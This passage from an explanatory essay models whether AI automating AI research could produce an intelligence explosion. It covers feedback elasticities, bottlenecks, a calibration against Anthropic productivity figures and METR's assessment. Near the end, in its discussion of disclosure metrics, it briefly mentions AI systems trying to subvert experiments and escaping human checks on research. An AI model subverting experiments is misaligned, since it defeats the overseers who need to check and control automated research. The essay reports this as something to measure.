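The feedback loop adds λ to the elasticity. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, the elasticity rises from 0.5 to 1.2, and research that would have fizzled out becomes explosive. If the two values are swapped, it rises only from 0.3 to 0.8, and progress still fizzles out. An explosion requires λ to be greater than β, meaning the gain from extra researchers must outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

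Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general condition, which doesn't assume that AI has replaced every researcher or that it helps only by adding workers. In their model, *A* is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can train an equally capable system with half the computing power. More efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to the research effort that produces better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of the elasticities along it, because each step scales the effect of the one before.

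Suppose a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises AI capabilities by 2 percent, a 1 percent gain in capabilities raises research effort by 0.5 percent, and a 1 percent gain in effort raises the flow of new improvements by 0.6 percent. This feedback loop contributes 2 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.6. If existing algorithms also help researchers find new ones directly, with an elasticity of 0.4, the total is exactly 1 and growth is exponential.

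To get the general condition, subtract the direct effect from both sides of "total greater than 1", then divide by what remains on the right:

*return to research × response of research effort to capabilities × response of capabilities to efficiency > 1*

The return to research measures how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. In the example, it is 0.6 divided by 1 − 0.4, which is 1. If growth has been steady, the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, so economists can estimate it from past data. Because those data come from human research, using the estimate to predict what AI research will achieve requires assuming that human and AI work combine into a single quantity of research effort.

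The other two terms are 0.5 and 2, so the product is again 1. If 1 percent more capability added 0.6 percent to research effort, the product would be 1.2 and progress would accelerate. At 0.4 percent, it would be 0.8 and progress would fizzle out. Someone who agrees with Good that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow has to defend a product above 1, and a sceptic has to say which term is too small.

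The condition also avoids part of the problem of measuring intelligence. If we squared every capability score, the response of effort to capabilities would halve and the response of capabilities to efficiency would double, so their product would stay the same. But the product shows only whether algorithmic efficiency accelerates. Whether capabilities also accelerate still depends on the scale, and on whether each gain in efficiency keeps raising capabilities by as much as before.

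Any of these elasticities can change. Suppose training an AI system involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed by 45 percent, and no improvement to it can cut the original total by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". The condition for acceleration can hold for a while and then fail, as AI uses up the improvements it is good at finding.

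### Why full automation is not enough

If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.7, progress slows down even when AI does all the research, because ideas still get harder to find.

Full automation could still have dramatic effects without an explosion. Suppose it makes research ten times as fast overnight, and the total elasticity is 0.8. A thousandfold gain would then take 16 months instead of 13.6 years. The accelerating curve in the table, which starts at the original speed, takes 3.4 years to reach the same gain. A large enough jump in speed can therefore matter more for the first thousandfold gain than whether growth is explosive.

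*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that even the current pace of efficiency gains would expand a fully automated research workforce a hundredfold. If efficiency triples every year, this expansion would take a little over four years. The report acknowledges that the evidence is preliminary and sometimes mixed, but argues that the feedback loop could overcome both diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate.

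An explosion doesn't require full automation either. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research as a large set of tasks, some of which only people can do. In the model, AI never takes over all the tasks, but progress can still accelerate without limit if the share left to people shrinks fast enough and AI's efficiency at the tasks it already does improves enough.

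If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit the speed-up, as Thorstad describes. If AI can do nine-tenths of the work, the limit is tenfold. Tadepalli's main calibration assumes that more of one task can partly make up for less of another, which raises the limit to about 370-fold. Each further halving of the human share raises it about sixfold, so the limit would not prevent an explosion if automation keeps advancing quickly.

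If only the range of tasks grows, a fixed supply of chips is spread over more tasks, so each gets less computing power, and the number of AI researchers doesn't rise. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth among AI researchers, and in Jones's model a fixed research population can't sustain even exponential growth.

Fast progress on one of Tadepalli's conditions can't make up for failure on the other. This is compatible with the product that Cunningham and colleagues derive, in which a strong term can offset a weak one, because the terms can change. As human tasks become the bottleneck, better AI adds less and less to total research effort, and the second term of the product falls.

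Companies could also use some of their AI researchers for other work, such as safety. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) shows that diverting a constant share of them only delays an explosion. In the example with an elasticity of 1.2, diverting half from the start would move the date of infinity from 4.6 years to 7.4. Under the paper's central estimates, turning the explosion into exponential growth would require diverting 47 percent of them when capability has risen tenfold and 85 percent when it has risen a thousandfold.

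### Can several kinds of research explode together?

Better software helps engineers design better chips, which help programmers test software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models such links as a network in which advances and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. It also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together overcome diminishing returns.

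Sectors whose growth would slow if each were on its own can grow explosively together. Suppose software research has a total elasticity of 0.8 by itself and chip research 0.6, and a 1 percent advance in either raises the flow of discoveries in the other by 0.3 percent. The pair accelerates if the product of the cross-effects is greater than the product of the amounts by which the two sectors fall short of 1. The first product is 0.09 (0.3 × 0.3) and the second is 0.08 (0.2 × 0.4), so the pair narrowly meets this condition. With cross-effects of 0.2, the first product is only 0.04, and growth slows. For larger networks, economists put all these elasticities into a matrix and check whether its largest eigenvalue, a measure of how strongly the whole network reinforces itself, is greater than 1.

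Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. In the simulation, full automation of software research and only 5 percent automation in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. Small amounts of automation in other sectors can matter because they strengthen both the research within each sector and the links between sectors.

The simulation assumes that software research is fully automated, so its six-year figure is not a forecast of when a singularity will happen. The result also depends on feedback staying strong. Davidson and colleagues find that it holds despite bottlenecks only if task automation advances fast enough, which is a further assumption.

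The one-sector equation shows how sensitive such a date can be to the elasticity. If technology starts growing at a rate that would triple it in a year, it reaches infinity in about six years with an elasticity of 1.15, 18 years with 1.05, and 91 years with 1.01. With an elasticity of 1, it never does. Halving the initial growth rate doubles each of these times. A small error in an elasticity near 1 can move the predicted singularity by decades or remove it. The network model has more elasticities to get wrong, although errors in different sectors might partly cancel out.

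The feedback can still matter if it stops before technology reaches infinity. On the six-year curve, technology has already improved a thousandfold after 3.9 years. If the elasticity then fell below 1, the model would no longer produce a singularity, but the thousandfold gain would still have happened.

The economic loop may take longer to have an effect, because better AI has to earn money or raise output before it can pay for new chips, which then have to be built. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this loop could in principle cause acceleration even without better algorithms, if each improvement in AI paid for enough extra computing power and data.

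### Experiments, training runs and data

A model with only AI workers and software leaves out the chips researchers use to test their ideas. Josh You of the research group Epoch AI, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, estimates that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and only 10 percent for the final training of the models it released. If every useful idea needs an experiment and the supply of chips is fixed, adding many more AI researchers might only lengthen the wait for chips.

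Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far research labour can replace computing power in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their baseline model the two are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not prevent an explosion. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, substitution is close to impossible, so more AI researchers would achieve little without a matching increase in computing power.

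Which of these opposite results is right depends on whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in the largest AI systems. If they can, clever planning reduces the number of chips they need, but if they can't, each new generation of AI makes the necessary experiments more expensive. Whitfill and Wu had little data on research computing and wages, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, so we don't yet know whether the bottleneck is decisive or unimportant.

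Computing power for training may be a separate limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others suggesting that algorithms for the first stage of training improved by 2.5 times a year at the frontier but only 1.5 times at small scales, which would mean that some improvements help only in large training runs. In an extreme version of this idea, a laboratory with 100 units of training power benefits from better algorithms until their efficiency also reaches 100. Further improvements then add nothing until the laboratory gets more chips.

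The record of algorithmic progress comes from a period of rapidly growing computing power, so it can't show how fast algorithms would improve without that growth. Researchers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because they expected more chips every year. With a fixed supply, they might have looked for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

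*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers about the prospect of AI doing their work. Possible constraints came up in 16 of the interviews, with computing power mentioned in 11 and data in 5. Some researchers thought more chips would solve the computing problem, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth. These counts show which constraints researchers worry about, but not how strong those constraints are.

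Data could limit the loop in a similar way. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most apparent progress in algorithms is really progress in data. Filtering text better seems to give only a one-time gain, but AI systems might be able to create new exercises for their successors to practise on. Anson Ho and colleagues, by contrast, found that most algorithmic progress gets more out of the same data, which suggests data will not be a bottleneck.

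### Research that cannot be done in parallel

Even with enough chips and data, some work has to happen in order. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) points out that two teams that write the same paper produce only one paper's worth of ideas, whereas two identical factories produce twice as many goods as one. Extra researchers help only if a project can divide the work among them and combine the results.

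The Jones model allows for some duplication through λ, but it sets no limit on how fast a large enough team can work. With λ at 0.7, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 16,000 times as fast and finish a year's research in about half an hour. Trammell finds this implausible. No matter how many of today's engineers join a robot factory, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements before they can build on them.

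AI research faces two limits of this kind. First, some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't shorten each run. Second, a million AI researchers need to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and combine what they produce. Trammell calls the tools and methods that make this possible "parallelization technology". The scarcer of the two, researchers or parallelization technology, then limits useful research effort.

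If that technology keeps up with the number of researchers, the usual conclusions about an explosion still hold. If it improves more slowly but still more than offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, an explosion comes later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate but doesn't make it keep rising.

In the example with λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, if the limit on useful researchers applies from the start, the outcome depends on how much each doubling of efficiency raises that limit. If it raises the limit by 80 percent, technology reaches infinity after 9.7 years instead of 4.6. If it raises the limit by 50 percent, the growth rate falls toward zero. The dividing line is about 64 percent, and nobody knows which side of it real AI research would be on.

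Trammell still thinks automating research will probably cause a technological explosion. Copies of an AI can share code and experimental results immediately, so they may be much easier to coordinate than people. They could also become more intelligent or more varied in how they think, as well as more numerous. But a large one-time improvement in coordination doesn't remove the limit if the number of AI researchers keeps growing.

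Trammell proposes testing this by giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time. The problem could be to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that METR has tried something related. Its agents found cheap improvements to NanoGPT training at first, but performance roughly levelled off once spending reached a few thousand dollars per run. The experiment doesn't show whether this happened because the agents worked together poorly or because there were few improvements left that they could find.

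The length of each round of self-improvement also limits growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that the usual equations let every gain feed back instantly, whereas designing, training and testing a new AI system takes time. Suppose a system's capability starts at 1, and each round adds the square of its current capability. After five rounds, or two and a half years if each round takes six months, capability has passed three million, but it is still finite at every date.

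A true singularity requires the rounds of improvement to shorten quickly enough that their total length stays finite. Halving the length each time is more than enough. If the rounds instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the first hundred take just over five years, and the total keeps growing without limit. A minimum round length also rules out infinite improvement by any fixed date, but it doesn't rule out a three-million-fold gain in two and a half years.

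### Burtsev's reproduction number

An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other on average. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, applies the same idea to AI research, with a number for how much further improvement each small improvement brings about:

*R = χ × a / σ*

Here *a* is how strongly better AI would raise research productivity if none of the benefit were lost, χ is the fraction of that benefit that reaches the next system after testing and training, and σ is how quickly research gets harder. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if *R* is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues independently found a closely related threshold.

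With *a* at 3, χ at 0.5 and σ at 2, *R* is 0.75. If a laboratory gets better at checking and using the ideas its AI produces, χ might rise to 0.8 and *R* to 1.2. The laboratory would then have crossed the threshold without a more intelligent AI, and people may still be doing much of the work. So self-improvement may start to amplify itself at a different time from full automation or the arrival of human-level AI.

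Fast progress alone does not show that *R* is above 1. In Burtsev's basic model, spending more money or hiring more people speeds up the feedback and the exhaustion of easy ideas equally, so progress gets faster while *R* stays the same. The rapid growth in METR's time horizons could therefore come mostly from growing investment.

A system can also cross the threshold without fast progress. Suppose *R* is 1.1, a development cycle takes six months, and the growing difficulty of research would by itself shrink any extra gain by about 20 percent a year. With the feedback included, an extra gain grows, but it takes almost 40 years to double, so nobody would notice from benchmark scores that the system had crossed the threshold. The length of the cycle also limits how fast gains can grow. If *R* is 2, they can at most double once per cycle, no matter how much a company spends.

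Burtsev illustrates these points with simulated histories of AI. The scale runs from 0 (today's AI) to 1 (the limit of current methods), with artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 0.5 and artificial superintelligence (ASI) at 0.8. Burtsev sets the no-feedback pace so that AGI arrives after 24 years, roughly in line with expert surveys, and then varies only *a*.

| Value of *a* | Highest *R* | Years to AGI | Years to ASI |
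|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21 | 74 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 13 | 25 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5 |

When *a* is 0.5, the system never comes close to the threshold, yet superintelligence arrives 22 years earlier than it would without feedback. When *a* is 3, *R* rises only slightly above 1 and falls below it again well before AGI, but the gap between AGI and ASI still shrinks from 72 years to 12. The strength of feedback therefore affects how much time society will have to prepare, both below and above the threshold.

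In all these histories, *R* eventually falls towards zero because research becomes much harder near the limit of current methods. A new scientific idea could raise the limit and start another burst of amplification. Burtsev therefore expects that self-improvement could come in episodes, which is less consistent with Vinge's picture of one decisive break.

Measuring *R* at a single company could also miss the threshold, because laboratories that learn enough from one another can have a combined *R* above 1 even if each laboratory's own *R* is below 1. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, three competing blocs each have an *R* below 1, but the network as a whole has an *R* of about 1.15. The arithmetic is the same as for software and chip research in the network model, with laboratories in place of sectors.

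### A conditional, not a forecast

Burtsev calls the scenarios conditional demonstrations and says that no direct estimates exist for *a* or for how fast research becomes harder in the model. The scenarios show what would follow from certain values without establishing which values are correct. The same is true of the six-year singularity in the network model.

Putting probabilities on the inputs doesn't turn such a model into a forecast. Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from ranges that cover the published estimates, and 49 percent of them produced an explosion. Tadepalli says explicitly that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so a shortage of chips for testing ideas could prevent an explosion even where both of the model's conditions hold.

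The exercise is more useful for showing what to measure. In Tadepalli's model, knowing how fast AI is becoming more efficient would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24 percent. Cunningham and colleagues are most uncertain about how much an improvement in AI adds to total research effort. They had almost no direct evidence on this because studies of AI's effect on productivity usually compare people with and without AI. Estimating it requires comparing people who use a better AI with people who use a worse one.

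## Is AI already accelerating its own development enough?

Without a study of that kind, Cunningham and colleagues calculated how large the missing number would have to be for progress to keep accelerating by itself, then checked whether the available evidence on productivity comes close. In September 2026 they concluded that AI was helping to improve AI, but not yet strongly enough. Two of them, writing for METR, call the calculation "very loose" and a first draft.

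### A threshold of 15 percent per point

AI progress sustains its own acceleration if three numbers multiply to more than 1: the return to research, how strongly research effort responds to AI capabilities, and how strongly capabilities respond to algorithmic efficiency.

For this calculation, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into this single scale, giving more credit for harder tests, so it can compare models that never took the same test. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores about 154, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4. The size of a point is arbitrary, but that doesn't affect the product.

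The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that efficiency triples every year. The leading companies have increased their staff two- to threefold a year, and the supply of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues therefore assume that research effort also triples every year, which makes the return 1.

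To estimate the response of capabilities, they compare the scores of models trained with different amounts of computing power. A 1 percent increase in computing power goes with a gain of about 0.065 points, and a tripling with a gain of about 7 points. They assume that a more efficient algorithm raises scores exactly as much as the equivalent amount of extra computing power. The response is 6.5 in the units of the condition.

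The product then reaches 1 if each additional point raises research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. The extra effort eventually makes algorithms about 15 percent more efficient, which adds another point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so for the product to reach 1, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

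To see whether a point is worth that much, Cunningham and colleagues look back to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9 percent per point, compounded. Since that is well below 15 percent, the product of the three numbers, which is the strength of the feedback loop, is only about 0.56. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, productivity would have had to rise almost twelvefold.

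### Which inputs are guesses?

The growth of algorithmic efficiency and the response of 6.5 come from data, although there is little data on training after 2024. The growth of research effort is partly a guess, because AI companies don't publish how they divide their research spending between people, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. The fourfold uplift is the opinion of staff who were rating a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. The assumption that AI gave no uplift in February 2025 is also a guess.

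The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were. A strength above 1 means self-sustaining acceleration.

| Change to the calculation | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Research effort doubles each year instead of tripling | 0.89 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 1.18 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year | 0.21 |
| Capabilities respond by 8 instead of 6.5 | 0.69 |
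| AI makes researchers twice as productive, not four times | 0.28 |
| Researchers' work makes up a third of research effort | 0.19 |
| The whole fourfold uplift came from the last 8 points | 1.13 |

Ho estimated in 2026 that efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting every stage of building a model, while the small-scale estimate by Gundlach and colleagues is only 1.5-fold. At tenfold growth, the threshold drops to about 7 percent a point. The fourfold uplift passes that threshold, so the disagreement between the two estimates is large enough to reverse the verdict.

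The response of capabilities would have to be about 11.5 to reverse it. An error in the other direction may be more likely. Newer models tend to use both more computing power and better algorithms, so a comparison that doesn't fully separate the two will overstate the effect of computing power. Computing power and algorithms also aren't interchangeable if some algorithms help only in large training runs.

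The row on researchers' share of the effort matters because making people four times as productive doesn't give them four times as many chips for experiments. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of training a model. If their work counts for a third of research effort, making them four times as productive raises total effort only about 1.6-fold.

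Averaging over 16 points could hide a recent change in the opposite direction. Cunningham and colleagues note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the last eight points brought all of the uplift, each brought about 19 percent, and the loop has already crossed the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the missing term without asking staff. A study by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson implies that one more point of capability is worth about as much as 15 to 30 percent more copies of the old model. The response of research effort is this percentage multiplied by the share of research spending used to run AI researchers. At 30 percent, the loop passes the threshold once that share exceeds about half, while at 15 percent it falls just short even if the company spends its whole research budget on running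 AI. No company publishes this share. If it were 10 percent, the strength of the loop would be only 0.1 to 0.2.

This estimate has weaknesses too, since it combines two studies that covered different tasks and different generations of models, and it assumes that companies divide their spending efficiently. But it doesn't rely on staff opinion, and it suggests the loop may be weaker than 0.56.

### Time saved and code written

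In early 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers working on large open-source projects they already knew well. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent.

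The trial measured how much time experts saved on familiar code, using tools that are now well out of date. It is weak evidence about the effect of current AI, but it shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. When METR later tried a similar experiment, many programmers held back tasks they were unwilling to do without AI, so that experiment probably missed much of the work on which AI helped most.

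The larger figures all come from people's own estimates. According to Cunningham and colleagues, technical workers in a METR survey published in May 2026 reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. The fourfold figure is the median answer from a March 2026 poll of 130 members of Anthropic's research teams. Anthropic asked them to compare their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI, on projects they would have done anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because of METR's research on how people overestimate such gains.

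METR (2026) had already found problems with staff survey evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, including the sample size, coarse questions and how the questions were framed. A bigger sample makes an average more precise, but it doesn't correct the average if most respondents overestimate.

Even an accurate figure for time saved would not show how much faster AI improves. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that overall progress would double if researchers did everything about five times as fast. Anthropic has estimated that doubling progress would take an uplift about ten times larger than the one it observes, which would mean around fortyfold. If progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' speed, a fourfold uplift would make progress 1.8 times as fast on Redwood's guess and 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's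 estimate.

Counts of code are accurate but measure progress less directly. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Human review of the code has also become a bottleneck.

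The eightfold figure may still be evidence about bottlenecks. Kwa, a METR researcher whose view some colleagues reject, argues that if engineers' other work were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could raise the amount of code only so far. A reader calculated that it could at most double if engineers had previously spent half their time on other work. An eightfold rise therefore means either that extra code can partly substitute for the other work, or that engineers now write code they would once have thought not worth writing. Anthropic reports some code of the second kind, including long-postponed repairs and exploratory tools.

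### How much of the research does AI lead?

Anthropic tested how well Claude models decide which experiment to run, a different skill from writing code for someone else's experiment. The test used 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. The models were given only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which was also given the rest of the session, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better. It favored the proposals from Claude Opus 4.5 in 51 percent of comparisons in November 2025, and those from Mythos Preview in 64 percent in April 2026.

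Anthropic had picked moments when its researchers chose badly, so those figures don't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than the researchers. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. The improvement from 51 to 64 percent is more informative, because all the models faced the same moments. It measures the quality of single decisions, and nobody has converted that into time saved or progress made.

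AI does much better when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so these results don't mean that AI could make training Anthropic's main models 52 times as fast.

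Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that AI led 26 percent of the company's research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

A 26 percent share of the work need not mean a large speed-up. If Claude took over 26 percent of a fixed set of tasks and did them instantly, people would still have to do the other 74 percent, so the whole set would get done at most 1.35 times as fast. Claude may also lead projects that people would never have started, which would increase its share without speeding up the original projects. The share grew more than 26-fold in six months, from under 1 percent, but it can't grow by that factor again because it would pass 100 percent.

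When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it said that the share of its research computing power spent on running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. That share must have started under 1 percent, since it can't exceed 100 percent. If it was 10 percent in July, it was 0.1 percent in January.

OpenAI's figure measures an input to research, not its results. A company would increase spending on AI coders this quickly only if it expected them to be useful, so the growth is some evidence of their value. The growth also means research effort may now be increasing faster than threefold a year. If efficiency hasn't sped up to match, the return to research is below 1 and the loop is weaker than the calibration suggests.

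### Is Anthropic making progress faster?

Of these measures, only progress gained bears directly on the condition, and the best evidence on it is newer than the calibration. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training, staffing and AI use.

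The results appeared in November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic's models are probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

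This estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

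Scores can rise faster for reasons other than AI doing research. On Epoch AI's index, progress at the frontier sped up by about 90 percent in April 2024, when companies were beginning to train models to reason step by step. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the recent acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training doesn't explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

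Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so the estimate is stronger evidence than a company's claim about itself but weaker than an open study.

METR's figure describes the pace of progress, whereas the calibration requires the gain in research effort per point, so the figure can't simply replace the fourfold uplift, but the two can be compared. If a loop has a strength of 0.5, one extra point of progress brings another half-point, then a quarter-point, and so on, for a total that approaches two points. More generally, if the strength is *L*, with *L* below 1, and the numbers of people and chips keep growing at a steady rate, progress eventually becomes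 1/(1 − *L*) times as fast as it would be without feedback.

With the calibration's strength of 0.56, progress would eventually be 2.3 times as fast. If METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up is right and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which corresponds to a strength of 0.42. A threefold speed-up due entirely to AI would correspond to 0.67. Anthropic's progress could therefore become two or even three times as fast without self-sustaining acceleration.

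This comparison can't show that the loop is below the threshold, because it assumes that the pace has settled at its new level. If the loop's strength were above 1, progress would also reach twice its original pace as it accelerated. Later measurements could distinguish the two cases, since the pace should level off if the strength is below 1 and keep rising if it is above 1.

The same caution applies to a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy called "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) describes it as requiring that capabilities improve twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI has automated research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving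 twice as fast. By early November Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early warning threshold. A loop strength of only 0.5 is enough to keep progress at twice its earlier speed, so crossing Anthropic's threshold would not by itself mean that progress had become self-sustaining.

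### What researchers want companies to publish

Much of the uncertainty in the calibration concerns numbers that AI companies already have or could collect. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, and how the companies divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research. They also ask what share of technical advances AI produces. The first two would greatly improve the estimate of the return to research, and the amount spent on running AI systems that do research would also help estimate the missing term.

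They also suggest more detailed disclosures. Companies could publish the computing power behind models released since 2024, count researchers separately from other engineers, and report total research spending each year with an index of their own costs. Without such an index, outsiders can't tell how much research the money buys, because computing gets cheaper quickly while salaries don't.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader set of 14 metrics. Several could be used directly in the calibration, including how much less computing power a company needs each year to reach the same test score, how many researchers it employs, how it uses its chips, and how much of its research budget goes on computing. The paper also proposes software that records how researchers spend their time, which would show whether AI frees them to work on new ideas or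 leaves them checking its output.

Other metrics on the list concern human control of the research, such as how often AI-written work turns out to have defects, how often AI systems try to subvert experiments, and what they are allowed to do without a person's approval. These metrics aren't part of the condition for acceleration, but progress at any speed is more dangerous when people can't check it. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report some of the sensitive figures to governments confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals.

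Anthropic's September publication does part of this by covering the share of research that AI leads, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Chan and colleagues set no clear limit for how much automation is too much, and that companies haven't said what values of their metrics would make them restrict automation. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for the overall pace of progress, but it may be hard to tell that the company has crossed it until some time afterwards.

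### The missing experiment

Better accounts still wouldn't show how much more research gets done with each additional point of AI capability. To measure that, Cunningham and colleagues want a randomised trial comparing better AI with worse AI. A company could randomly assign different models to research teams, give every team the same computing power, and compare how much each team improved the efficiency of training.

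The models would need to be far enough apart to keep the trial to a practical size. With models one point apart, such as Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, the trial would have to distinguish a 9 percent gain from a 15 percent one. METR's 2025 trial of 246 tasks had a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Cutting that to 3 percentage points would take 36 times as many tasks, or nearly 9,000. With models eight points apart, gains of 9 percent a point would double research effort, while gains at the 15 percent threshold would more than triple it, so a much smaller trial could detect the difference.

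Such a trial would slow down a company competing with others, because some of its researchers would have to work with an outdated model for months. They might also refuse, as some programmers did in METR's later experiment. And a small trial could miss a shortage of chips that appears only when every team in the company speeds up at once.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring that bottleneck by also varying how much labour and computing power teams receive, perhaps using AI labour in place of people to save money. Their cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both. A company could do this within a week, but the answers would again be staff opinion.

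## Would a singularity show in economic statistics?

AI companies keep most of their numbers on self-improvement private, but governments publish figures on output, wages and investment, and a singularity that transformed the economy should eventually appear in those figures. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) built a growth model that contains a singularity, derived the signs that should appear as one approaches, and looked for them in US data.

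### Why substitution decides the outcome

People need food and other physical goods as well as information, and making almost anything takes labour, energy and materials. If computing becomes nearly free while these don't, the effect on growth depends on how easily firms and consumers can substitute information for them. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1 percent.

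If the elasticity is above 1, firms respond to cheaper computing by buying so much more that computing takes a larger share of their spending. If it is below 1, their purchases rise too little to offset the fall in price, so computing's share shrinks and further improvements matter less and less.

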